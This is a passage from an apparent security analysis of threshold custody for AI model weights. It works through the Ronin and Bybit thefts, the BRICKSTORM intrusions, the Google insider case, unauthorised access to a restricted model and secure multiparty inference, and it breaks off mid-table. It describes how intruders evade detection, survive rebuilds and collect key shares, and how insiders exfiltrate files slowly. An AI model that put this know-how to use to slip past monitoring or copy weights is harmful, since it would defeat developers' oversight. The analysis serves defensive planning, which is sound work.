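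Even on the new machines, the data's secrecy depends partly on the voters. Before an upgrade, the old software checks that voters have approved the new version, then gives it the key to the disk. If a machine cannot start, voters can approve special recovery software that uses the broken version's key. Operators cannot do this alone, and the network needed no emergency recovery in 2025. But whoever controlled the vote could approve software that copied the data out. The Internet Computer accepts this risk so that a software fault does not destroy its users' data. RAND would not allow a way to recover lost keys at SL5.

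## The Ronin bridge theft: five of nine keys lost

In March 2022, attackers stole almost $620 million from the Ronin blockchain by exploiting a link between custodians. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of the network's nine validators, the machines that confirm transactions. One company ran four of them and still had an old permission to obtain signatures from a fifth. Nobody has shown that linked providers on the Internet Computer, another blockchain, misused their key shares.

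Sky Mavis, which makes the online game Axie Infinity, built the Ronin blockchain for the game's players. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger blockchain, through a bridge that held their deposits on the Ethereum side. Any five of the nine validators could release the deposits, so this was threshold custody, even though each validator had its own private key rather than a share of a single key.

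### One break-in and one old permission

*Back to Building*, the Ronin operator's review of the theft, says that Sky Mavis employees constantly received deceptive messages tailored to them, and that attackers compromised one employee this way. The attackers used that employee's access to enter the company's systems and take control of its four validators, which left them one short of the five signatures they needed.

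The fifth signature came from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) traces Sky Mavis's access to this validator to November 2021, when Sky Mavis had too many users to handle and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. About three months later, the attackers used it from inside Sky Mavis's systems.

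In its accounts of this step, the operator sometimes says that the attackers had all five private keys and sometimes that they got Axie DAO's signature through the permission. The bridge would have paid out either way, because it checked only the signatures.

In practice, an attacker could meet the threshold of five by compromising one organisation, Sky Mavis, and using one forgotten permission. Without that permission, an attacker inside Sky Mavis would still have needed only one more validator.

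Refreshing keys or shares would probably not have prevented the theft, because a single intrusion exposed four of these validators together, and any new keys would have gone to the same four machines. Refreshing also does not cancel a permission. Under RAND's SL3 measures, permissions expire unless somebody renews them, which could have closed this route if the renewal period was short. A yearly renewal would have left the permission in force on the day of the theft.

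### Six days before anyone noticed

On 23 March the attackers withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency that tracks the dollar, in two transactions. Sky Mavis, which had no proper system for monitoring large outflows, discovered the theft on 29 March, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so users would have no similar problem to report.

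The FBI blamed the theft on Lazarus Group and APT38, which it associates with North Korea (quoted in UPI, 2022). The U.S. Treasury called it the largest virtual currency heist at the time.

Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight and replaced all its validators. It had originally chosen five because some validators fell behind the others or got stuck while catching up. A higher threshold makes such faults more disruptive. If each of nine validators were independently offline 5 percent of the time, they would be unable to meet a threshold of five about 0.003 percent of the time and a threshold of eight about 7 percent of the time. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the same trade-off in services that sign jointly, and gives 2-of-3 instead of 3-of-3 as an example of a practical compromise.

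About a week after discovering the theft, Sky Mavis acknowledged that its hurry to gain users may have led it to cut corners on security, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers 'Made Some Trade-offs' That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*. Sky Mavis identified the small number of validators as the root cause. It increased the number to 11 and aimed for 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. Adding validators helps only to the extent that other organisations control them, because the same break-in would also have exposed any extra validators Sky Mavis ran itself.

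When the bridge reopened in June 2022, Ronin required 70 percent of validators to sign an ordinary withdrawal and 90 percent to sign one of $1 million or more. Withdrawals of at least $10 million also needed human review and could take seven days. Smaller withdrawals shared a limit of $50 million a day. At that rate, stealing $620 million would take about 13 days, and a thief who went unnoticed for six days could still take $300 million. An administrator could also reset the limit if users reached it early in the day.

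Sky Mavis and its backers repaid the users, although 56,000 ether belonging to Axie DAO remained uncovered.

The bridge failed again in August 2024, although no validator lost a key. Halborn's *Explained* attributes the incident to a software upgrade that skipped a setup step and left the required number of votes at zero. The threshold was a software setting, so a mistake in one upgrade made every validator's approval unnecessary. The people who took about $12 million from the bridge returned it, and Ronin's reward programme was to pay them $500,000, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024).

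### Counting custodians who can fail separately

The number of keys is a poor guide to how many separate break-ins an attacker needs. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, argue that a single organisation is by definition a single party. In their example, a developer splits users' keys among machines at several cloud companies but administers all the machines, so an attacker with the developer's credentials can recover every key. Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, similarly reject arrangements in which one administrator or cloud provider controls all the parties' machines. A dishonest employee at a shared data centre, for instance, might be able to read every party's memory.

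Custodians can be separate in one respect and linked in another.

| What custodians share | How one failure can affect several of them |
|---|---|
| Employer | An intruder moves through the company's systems, or a manager orders staff to cooperate |
| Administrator | One stolen account controls all their machines |
| Software | The same flaw or faulty update affects every copy |
| Supplier | An attacker tampers with a product they all use |
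| Building | One physical break-in or fire reaches all the equipment |
| Jurisdiction | One government can seize the machines or block access |

The real threshold is the smallest number of failures that would give an attacker enough shares. It can be found by counting the shares an attacker would gain from each common failure. Suppose any three of five shares are enough. If one company holds three and another holds two, the attacker only needs to take over the first. If three companies hold two, two and one, the attacker needs two companies. If five companies hold one each, the attacker needs three, provided the companies don't share an administrator or a vulnerable program. An attacker who takes over one custodian also gains the shares of any other custodian it has permission to sign for.

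The US National Security Agency's two-supplier rule for encryption devices deals with one row of the table, but removing every link is much harder. Dauterman and colleagues describe absolute separation as very hard to achieve, and suggest using different organisations, clouds, types of hardware and perhaps locations as a good approximation. Such separation slows everyday work because engineers must test and debug across organisations that release software in different ways. Meta initially needed months to add each new advertiser to a system that computes jointly on both parties' data.

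For an AI developer, the most awkward link between keyholders is their shared employer. Five senior employees can stop one colleague from acting alone, but they probably use the same company accounts, computers and security staff. Outside custodians would remove that link, but they could block the company from using its own model.

### How common failures change the odds

In the earlier 3-of-5 calculation, weekly refresh and eviction reduced the yearly risk from independent break-ins to about 0.05 percent. Now suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance each week that one common failure exposes all five custodians at once. Over a year, the chance of at least one such failure is

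1 − 0.999⁵² ≈ 5.1%,

or about a hundred times the risk from independent break-ins.

| Refresh and eviction | Independent break-ins only | With the common failure added |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 36% |
| Every 13 weeks | 5.9% | 11% |
| Every 4 weeks | 0.75% | 5.8% |
| Every week | 0.05% | 5.1% |

Refresh is still worth having, since the total yearly risk would be 36 percent without it. But moving from monthly to weekly refresh lowers that risk by less than one percentage point, and even hourly refresh could not bring it below 5 percent. Halving the chance of a common failure would lower the risk with weekly refresh to about 2.6 percent.

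The 0.1 percent figure is only illustrative. No one appears to have measured how often a shared failure defeats threshold custody. Publicly known thefts are a poor sample because schemes that work attract little attention.

### Approving something other than what the screen shows

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. At least three people had to approve transfers from the wallet involved, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The required people approved the transfer with their own keys, but the attackers had changed what the signers saw, so the signers believed the transfer was routine.

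The weak point was a supplier they all relied on. The team behind the wallet software said that the attackers had compromised one of its developers' machines (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). Outside investigators found no flaw in the wallet's contracts, the programs on the blockchain that enforce the approval rule.

An analyst in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said the signers approved the transaction without checking its full details on their hardware devices, which could have given them a second view of it. The signers don't bear all the blame. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) points out that engineers built wallet signatures for computers to verify, and people often see only fragments of what they are authorising. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends checking each transaction with a separate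 program on a separate, secure computer.

More signers would not have helped if they had all looked at the same false screen. In *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) therefore want every group large enough to approve a transaction to include at least one honest participant who checks it independently. A *t*-of-*n* scheme needs *n* − *t* + 1 such participants, which is three for 3-of-5 approval. If only two custodians check, an attacker can send the request to the other three.

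A larger theft, from the exchange Binance in October 2026, may have involved a similar weakness. Binance estimated its loss at $6.3 billion and said it had found no evidence of leaked private keys. It initially reported unauthorised withdrawal requests, but at the end of October it had not established how the breach happened, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

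The same problem would arise if custodians approved the release of a key that decrypts model weights. A request might name an approved server while the key went to a different machine, or to that server running altered software. Custodians who could see only the request would have no reason to refuse it.

### The internet's root key

Threshold custody also has a long record of apparently safe use. One example is the root key of DNSSEC, a system of signatures that lets computers check that internet address records are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, has managed this key since 2010, and no theft of it appears to have become public.

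ICANN keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States and never connects them to a network. Each site has seven outside volunteers called crypto officers. According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, activating the key takes the credentials of three of the seven, and recovering certain backup material takes five of another seven volunteers. The 14 current officers listed in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 13 countries, and the rules exclude anyone considered directly affiliated with ICANN or Verisign, the company that prepares the signing requests.

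The officers also have a good chance to see what is happening. Verisign prepares each request a month or two in advance, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN staff then follow a written script in front of the officers, outside auditors and a public livestream. The officers, who are volunteers, never handle the key itself.

Some links remain. ICANN runs both sites, and one of the officers worries in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the US government could prevent foreign officers from attending.

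The larger difference from model weights is how often people need the secret. ICANN holds four ceremonies a year, and each produces signatures for a whole calendar quarter. Once, when a safe lock failed, the ceremony could wait two days. A model that serves the public needs its weights every second, so custodians cannot gather to inspect each use. ICANN can also replace the root key, but replacing stolen weights does not stop the thief from running the old ones. The root key's procedures would be better suited to rare decisions, such as opening an offline backup of a model or approving new software for the machines that hold it.

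## The BRICKSTORM intrusions: attackers who stayed undetected for months

The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, but in a spying campaign that Google described in September 2025, intruders stayed inside companies' networks for an average of 393 days. A custodian who refreshed shares weekly would have done so 56 times in that period, and an intruder on the custodian's machine could have read every new share.

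### Targets and stolen data

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, had investigated since March 2025. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return to a machine and control it. The victims included law firms, technology companies, outsourcing firms and companies that run software online for their customers. Google suspects that the groups responsible have links to China. It thinks that, besides taking the victims' own secrets, they wanted to use stolen technical data to find unknown software flaws and service providers' systems to reach the providers' customers.

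The intruders mostly hid on network equipment and the servers that manage virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). Companies often don't monitor this equipment, and it cannot run ordinary security software. From there the intruders read the email of key people, in some cases developers and system administrators, and downloaded internal source code. In at least two cases they copied entire servers of the kind that store passwords or control logins. In another, they appear to have extracted every credential in a company's password vault.

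Someone planning to steal model weights slowly would want much the same things, although no public account appears to report that this campaign stole any weights.

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by the US agencies CISA and NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, attributes the campaign to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. It describes a case at an unnamed organisation in which the intruders also took cryptographic keys. They entered a web server on 11 April 2024 and, the same day, copied the account database from a domain controller, a server that checks users' passwords and permissions. The next day they reached a second domain controller, on the internal network, and later copied its database too. This gave them the credentials of an outside company that managed some of the victim's systems, which they used to reach the server that controlled the victim's virtual machines.

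They also exported keys from a server that confirms users' identities to other services. If these included the server's signing key, the intruders could have impersonated users to those services. They kept access until at least 3 September 2025, nearly 17 months after they entered.

By December 2025, investigators had linked the campaign to dozens of organisations and traced it back at least three years, according to CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware*. Google expected companies to keep finding traces of it for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*.

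### Why another figure is 14 days

Investigators call the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery the dwell time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the company's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before. The BRICKSTORM figure is 28 times as long.

Part of the difference is statistical, because a few very long intrusions can raise the average far above the median, which is the middle case. If five intrusions last 5, 9, 14, 100 and 1,000 days, the median is 14 days but the average is about 226.

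The attackers also differ, because Mandiant's median covers every kind of attacker it investigated. Of the groups it observed, 41 percent wanted money and 16 percent were spies. Criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, have to reveal themselves to collect, and they did so in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. But CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that ransomware made up only 13 percent of all investigations, so ransomware attackers announced themselves in only about 6 percent of the total. Faster detection does more to lower the median. Companies found just over half of the intrusions themselves, and the median in those cases was nine days, compared with 25 when an outsider alerted them.

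Mandiant's median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so begin with an insider's access.

These figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, which probably include some of the longest. Some intruders may also have arrived earlier than investigators could establish, because many BRICKSTORM victims had already deleted their logs from the time of the break-in. Mandiant says that companies typically keep such logs for only 90 days.

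A thief collecting shares of a valuable key would have good reason to avoid detection, so the espionage figures are a better guide than the 14-day median to how long the thief might go undetected. Good custodians might find intruders faster than Mandiant's clients did, but there is no published figure for how much faster.

### Refreshing shares without removing the intruder

Refreshing the shares gives no added protection at a compromised custodian until someone removes the intruder, so the risk in the earlier 3-of-5 example depends on how long intruders stay. As before, each custodian has a 1 percent chance of being compromised each week, and the shares change weekly. Suppose every intruder stays for the same length of time before the defenders evict them. The attacker gets the secret by holding three custodians' shares from the same week.

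| Time each intruder stays | Weekly refreshes during the stay | Approximate chance of losing the secret within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Until just before the next refresh | 0 | 0.05% |
| 14 days | 2 | 0.9% |
| 122 days | 17 | 15% |
| 393 days | 56 | 33% |

If intruders stay for 393 days, refreshing does not lower the risk, because an intruder who enters in the first week is still there at the end of the year. Refreshing more often hardly helps against long stays. If intruders stay for 122 days, moving from weekly to hourly refresh would lower the yearly risk by only about one percentage point, and finding them in half the time would lower it far more.

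Long stays also make it hard to know what an intruder took. A custodian who keeps 90 days of logs and refreshes shares weekly can examine about 13 refresh periods, but an intruder who stayed 393 days was present for more than 50. The custodian would have to assume that the intruder has all the older shares. Those shares are harmless only if the other custodians kept their own shares from the same weeks secret and then erased them.

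### Rebuilding machines on a schedule

Erasing each machine at fixed intervals and reinstalling it from a clean copy can evict intruders that custodians have not noticed. If custodians rebuild every machine before each refresh, the low risks calculated earlier for prompt eviction apply even if nobody detects the break-in. This assumes that rebuilding removes the intruder and forces them to start over.

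Restarting a machine does not remove BRICKSTORM, which starts again when the machine does. The US and Canadian agencies found that it can also reinstall itself if something disrupts it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says that such footholds on network equipment routinely survive both restarts and standard clean-up.

Reinstalling the system should remove the BRICKSTORM footholds that Yoder and colleagues describe, because they relied on changes to ordinary startup files. But even a full reinstallation can miss changes to firmware, the software built into a machine's components. An intruder who had altered the firmware could still have access afterwards, and the custodian might have to replace the hardware to be sure the intruder was gone.

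Administration systems are a more immediate problem, because an intruder who controls them may not need to enter the custodians' machines. In the BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders used the management server to copy other servers' disks, and the security software on those servers did not detect it. If a developer ran all five custodians as virtual machines under one management server, an intruder there could copy all five shares in the same week and do so again after every rebuild. The developer therefore has to rebuild the management server along with the custodians, and replace any passwords and keys the intruder could have used to return.

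Restoring a system from a backup can also restore an intruder's backdoor. In several cases the intruders had deleted BRICKSTORM from the victim's machines, and investigators found it only in backups. If an intruder entered 393 days ago, any backup from the past year might be infected. Mandiant recommends restoring systems in an isolated environment where staff can clean and check them before they go back into use. Its scanning rules have found BRICKSTORM in some customers' backups, but a scan detects only malware that matches its rules, and Yoder and colleagues did not see the same samples reused across their investigations.

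The order of rebuilding also matters. The intruders typically worked through one infected machine and kept two or more others in reserve. At one victim, they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had started and set it to stay silent for months. If custodians share a network and rebuild one machine at a time, an intruder can use a machine that hasn't been rebuilt yet to get back into one that has. Rebuilding all the machines together prevents this, but nobody can use the secret in the meantime. Custodians in separate organisations with separate administrators can take turns more safely.

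### How often custodians fall together

To choose a refresh interval, a developer would want to know how often an attacker can take over several well-guarded custodians within one interval. No public dataset appears to measure this. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that needed an investigation, so they don't show how many similar organisations the same attackers failed to enter. Mandiant also counts each incident separately, whereas the security of threshold custody depends on how many custodians are compromised at about the same time.

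The number of BRICKSTORM victims has the same problem. Suppose the intruders entered 50 organisations in three years. If they had tried 1,000, they breached about 1.7 percent a year. If they had tried 100,000, they breached about 0.017 percent a year. Neither rate would help much in estimating the risk to five custodians whom a capable state had singled out, since the attacker could keep trying until it succeeded. The 1 percent weekly rate in the example is therefore only a way to compare defences, and a real rate could be much lower or higher.

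In the case the agencies investigated, the intruders reached a web server and two domain controllers inside a single network in two days. If these machines had been three of five custodians, a weekly refresh would probably have been too slow. The outside company's credentials would add to the danger if the same company also managed other custodians, because one theft could then give intruders access to several organisations.

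Shared software can have the same effect. Kutscher estimates that attackers in 2025 began exploiting flaws an average of seven days before the supplier released a fix. Until the fix is released, an attacker who knows of a flaw could break into the systems of every custodian that runs the affected program.

### Whether AI raises the rate

AI was probably not a major cause of the break-ins in Mandiant's 2025 figures. Mandiant does not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI, and says that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. The evidence from autumn 2026 is different, though it covers only a few months.

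*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that in early November experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws suppliers were finding. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

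*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found attackers using AI agents with software originally built for testing a company's defences. The agents searched more thoroughly than people, worked faster and cost little to run in large numbers. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it warned that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Ronin's attackers used a permission that had been forgotten in much the same way.

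In December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors ("super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI). The attackers quickly combined several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrator control, and they used new credentials as soon as they found them. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

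Neither agency's warning includes a rate of successful break-ins, and security companies disagree about how much has changed. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms blamed AI for more attacks than they could handle, while others did not see the same pressure.

These reports make it likely that AI is raising the rate at which poorly defended organisations are breached. They are weaker evidence about custodians who have already fixed the common mistakes. The best evidence that strong defences may also be at risk is a test described in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests, even though the network contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC called this a significant step up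 in capability. But success in a simulated network doesn't show how often such a model would defeat a real custodian, or three of them in the same week.

Threshold custody is very sensitive to this rate. In the 3-of-5 example with weekly refresh and prompt eviction, raising each custodian's weekly chance of compromise from 1 to 2 percent increases the yearly risk from 0.05 to 0.4 percent. At 10 percent a week, the yearly risk is about 36 percent, which is higher than at 1 percent a week with no refresh.

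Custodians could compensate for a higher break-in rate, up to a point, by refreshing more often. When the risk is small, it grows with the cube of the break-in rate and the square of the time between refreshes. If the break-in rate doubles, that time has to be about 2.8 times shorter to keep the risk the same, so custodians who had refreshed weekly would need to refresh, and evict any intruders, every two and a half days. Refreshing a key that often is easy, but rebuilding every machine would be much more disruptive.

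AI could also make attacks more closely linked. A human team might approach custodians one after another, but many agents can try all five at once and check the others for any mistake they find at one. Refresh offers little protection if three custodians are then compromised on the same afternoon.

For now, AI-assisted attackers are easier to notice than the BRICKSTORM intruders. The NCSC describes AI-assisted activity as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future tools may be stealthier. The FBI advises organisations to let their systems automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate infected machines, and to have staff review these actions afterwards. It also recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that allow only a specific task. Automatic isolation could shorten an intruder's stay from months to minutes, but only if the intruder is detected.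 An attacker who learned to trigger it could also take custodians offline. In a 3-of-5 scheme, false alarms at three custodians would make the key unavailable.

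## The Google engineer convicted of copying AI trade secrets

Unlike the BRICKSTORM intruders, who had to break into a network, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had permission to read the files he took. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets about the chips, servers and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of trade secret, none of which includes model weights. But Ding gathered the files a few at a time over almost a year, and a patient insider might gather the means to reach model weights in the same way.

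### A year of copying

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him access to sensitive files that Google restricted to employees whose work related to them. According to the indictment, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

| Date | What happened, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
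| May 2019 | Ding starts work at Google |
| 21 May 2022 | He uploads the first files |
| June 2022 | He receives emails about an offer to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of the main uploads |
| By 30 May 2023 | He has founded his own company in China |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second account, and Google notices |
| 29 December 2023 | Google finds the earlier uploads |

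Published totals for the copied material differ. The indictment mentions more than 1,000 files, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* gives the government's later count of 1,255 documents, with about 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers to more than 2,000 pages, probably because it counts only those that contained trade secrets.

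The 1,255 documents average about 25 a week over the 346 days, which would be hard to tell apart from an engineer's ordinary reading. Ding was allowed to read the documents but not to move them to a personal account.

### How Google found out

Google was already watching for this kind of theft. It logged employees' file transfers, and software and analysts looked for suspicious patterns in records of who had entered its buildings and network, but it did not discover the main uploads while they were happening.

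After Google noticed the upload of 2 December, Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had permanently deleted all non-public information from his job. He did not mention the files he had taken earlier, and Google did not yet know about them. Later that month, according to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded them to his own computer.

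On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. It cut off his access, searched the history of his network activity and found the earlier uploads, which it had recorded but no one had examined. The first upload was 587 days old and the last was 241 days old.

Ding's first cloud account still held more than 1,000 confidential files when the FBI searched it in January 2024. A signed promise is evidently poor evidence that someone has deleted files. Share refresh depends on similar promises from custodians that they have deleted their old shares.

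### Verdict, sentence and appeal

The jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Seven counts were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage. Only economic espionage requires a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

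In August 2026 the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. The judge found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

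Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). The judge also ordered him to pay a fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. By October Ding was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

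According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Google still did not discover it for 19 months.

### What threshold custody would have changed

Threshold custody would have hardly protected these files, because Google's engineers needed to read them to do their jobs. Requiring a colleague's approval each time somebody opened one would have taken too much time. If 500 engineers each opened ten restricted documents a day and each approval took two minutes, approvals would take 167 hours of work a day, or about 21 full-time jobs. Ding's colleagues would also have had little reason to refuse his requests, because the documents related to his work.

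Refresh would not have helped either, because the documents Ding copied stayed readable. He could combine one he copied in May 2022 with one he copied a year later.

Engineers have to read a chip design to use it, and they can then remember it or write it down. Weights are easier to protect in this respect, because most staff can use a model through the restricted interfaces RAND recommends without reading its weights.

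Limits on outgoing data are also poorly suited to protecting documents. Even at a megabyte per page, Ding's 14,000 pages would total 14 gigabytes, less than the 20 gigabytes a year that RAND's SL3 limit would allow for a two-terabyte model.

Threshold custody would have made it hard for an engineer in Ding's position to steal a model from an encrypted backup, because other custodians would have had to help release the key. It would have been less of an obstacle while the model was running, because Ding developed software for the machines that hold the weights in usable form.

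### When insiders cooperate

Two employees who cooperate can satisfy a two-person rule, but there appears to be no published figure for how often staff at AI developers steal together. Court cases may not be a reliable guide, since they include only thieves who were caught.

The government charged only Ding. The indictment describes a colleague who did him a favour at the office while he was in China, but it does not allege that the colleague knew about the copied files. Custodians could also unknowingly help a thief by approving a request from someone they trust without checking it.

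Both the threshold and the number of authorised people matter. Suppose each authorised person independently has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief. The groups below match RAND's three SL3 limits on access.

| People authorised | Chance that at least one is willing | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39% | 8.9% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% | 7.9% |

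If any two of 100 people can approve a release, raising the threshold to three lowers the risk from 26 to 7.9 percent. Cutting the group to 20 while keeping the threshold at two lowers the risk to 1.7 percent. These figures are illustrative. The real risk may be lower because willing people have to find each other, and approaching the wrong colleague could expose the plan. It may be higher if an outsider recruits several people or if close friends hold the approval rights.

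### Vetting and its costs

Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload. If he formed the plan during that time, a check at hiring could not have found it. His 346 days of copying could also have fallen between two of the draft's repeat checks.

A check in late 2023 might have done better, because Ding was by then presenting his company to investors, but only if it covered undeclared business interests. If the judge was right about his motives, a check designed to find foreign agents might have found nothing.

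Ding's case also gives a practical reason to doubt, as the SL5 Task Force does, that private vetting is enough. Google could search its logs and take back its laptop, but the stolen files were in Ding's personal accounts. The FBI needed warrants to search those accounts and his home.

Closer vetting is more intrusive for employees. Google already records when and where staff enter its buildings and compares this with where they log in. It also restricts network access for employees who travel to certain countries, including China and Iran. That restriction probably affects people with family there most, and few of them are likely to be stealing anything. False alarms also harm honest employees. If a company with 1,000 staff wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each month, it would question about ten innocent people each time.

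Letting fewer people work directly with the weights would also slow research, because everyone else would more often have to wait for one of them or do without. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the delay.

### Using a model without having its weights

A developer also has to trust people it does not employ. In April 2026, a few members of a private online forum began using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that one of them worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. The group provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence of its access.

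Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group used both the contractor's access and information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group therefore combined leaks that came from different organisations at different times.

The article describes people using the model, despite the word "leaked" in its headline, and none of these reports says that anyone copied the model's weights. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model on launch* (2026). The reported statement does not mention weights, but it would be hard to reconcile with someone having copied them from Anthropic's own systems.

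Splitting the weights or their key among custodians would not have kept the group out, because a running model answers any request its servers accept. Keeping intruders out at that stage depends on checking who sends each request and limiting what each contractor's account can do.

An operator can cut off unauthorised users only after it finds them. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. Even temporary access can do lasting harm, because anyone who used the model to find a software flaw would still know about the flaw after losing access. According to The Next Web, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in tests. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking.

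David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. That is a guess, since one group's success does not show that anyone else tried. He argued more convincingly that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. At the 1 percent rate in the table, a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone willing to help an outsider.

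## PUMA: running a language model without reassembling its weights

An engineer who works on the machines that run a model may be able to reach its weights, because those machines normally hold them whole. Secure multiparty computation avoids this by letting several servers calculate with shares of the weights, so no server ever has the full set. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described the first system to run a language model with 7 billion weights this way. The system took minutes to produce each token. Later systems are faster, but nobody appears to have run a frontier model this way.

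### Adding and multiplying with shares

PUMA uses three servers. The model's owner splits each weight into three random numbers that add up to it and gives each server a different two of the three. Any two servers together have all three numbers and could recover the weight. A single server lacks one number, which could be anything, so the two it has reveal nothing about the weight. This is 2-of-3 sharing that uses sums instead of Shamir's lines. The user splits the prompt the same way.

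PUMA works with remainders after division by 2⁶⁴, but this example uses 11 to keep the numbers small. Suppose a weight is 7 and the input is 2. The owner splits the weight into 2, 9 and 7, which total 18 and so leave a remainder of 7. The user splits the input into 5, 1 and 7, which total 13 and leave a remainder of 2.

To add the weight and the input, each server adds the matching numbers it already holds, without sending anything to the others. The three sums are 2 + 5 = 7, 9 + 1 = 10 and 7 + 7 = 14, and the last becomes 3, its remainder after division by 11. Together they make 20, which leaves remainder 9, the right answer.

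Multiplication is harder because multiplying two sums of three numbers produces nine products. The servers divide these up so that each calculates three from numbers it holds.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
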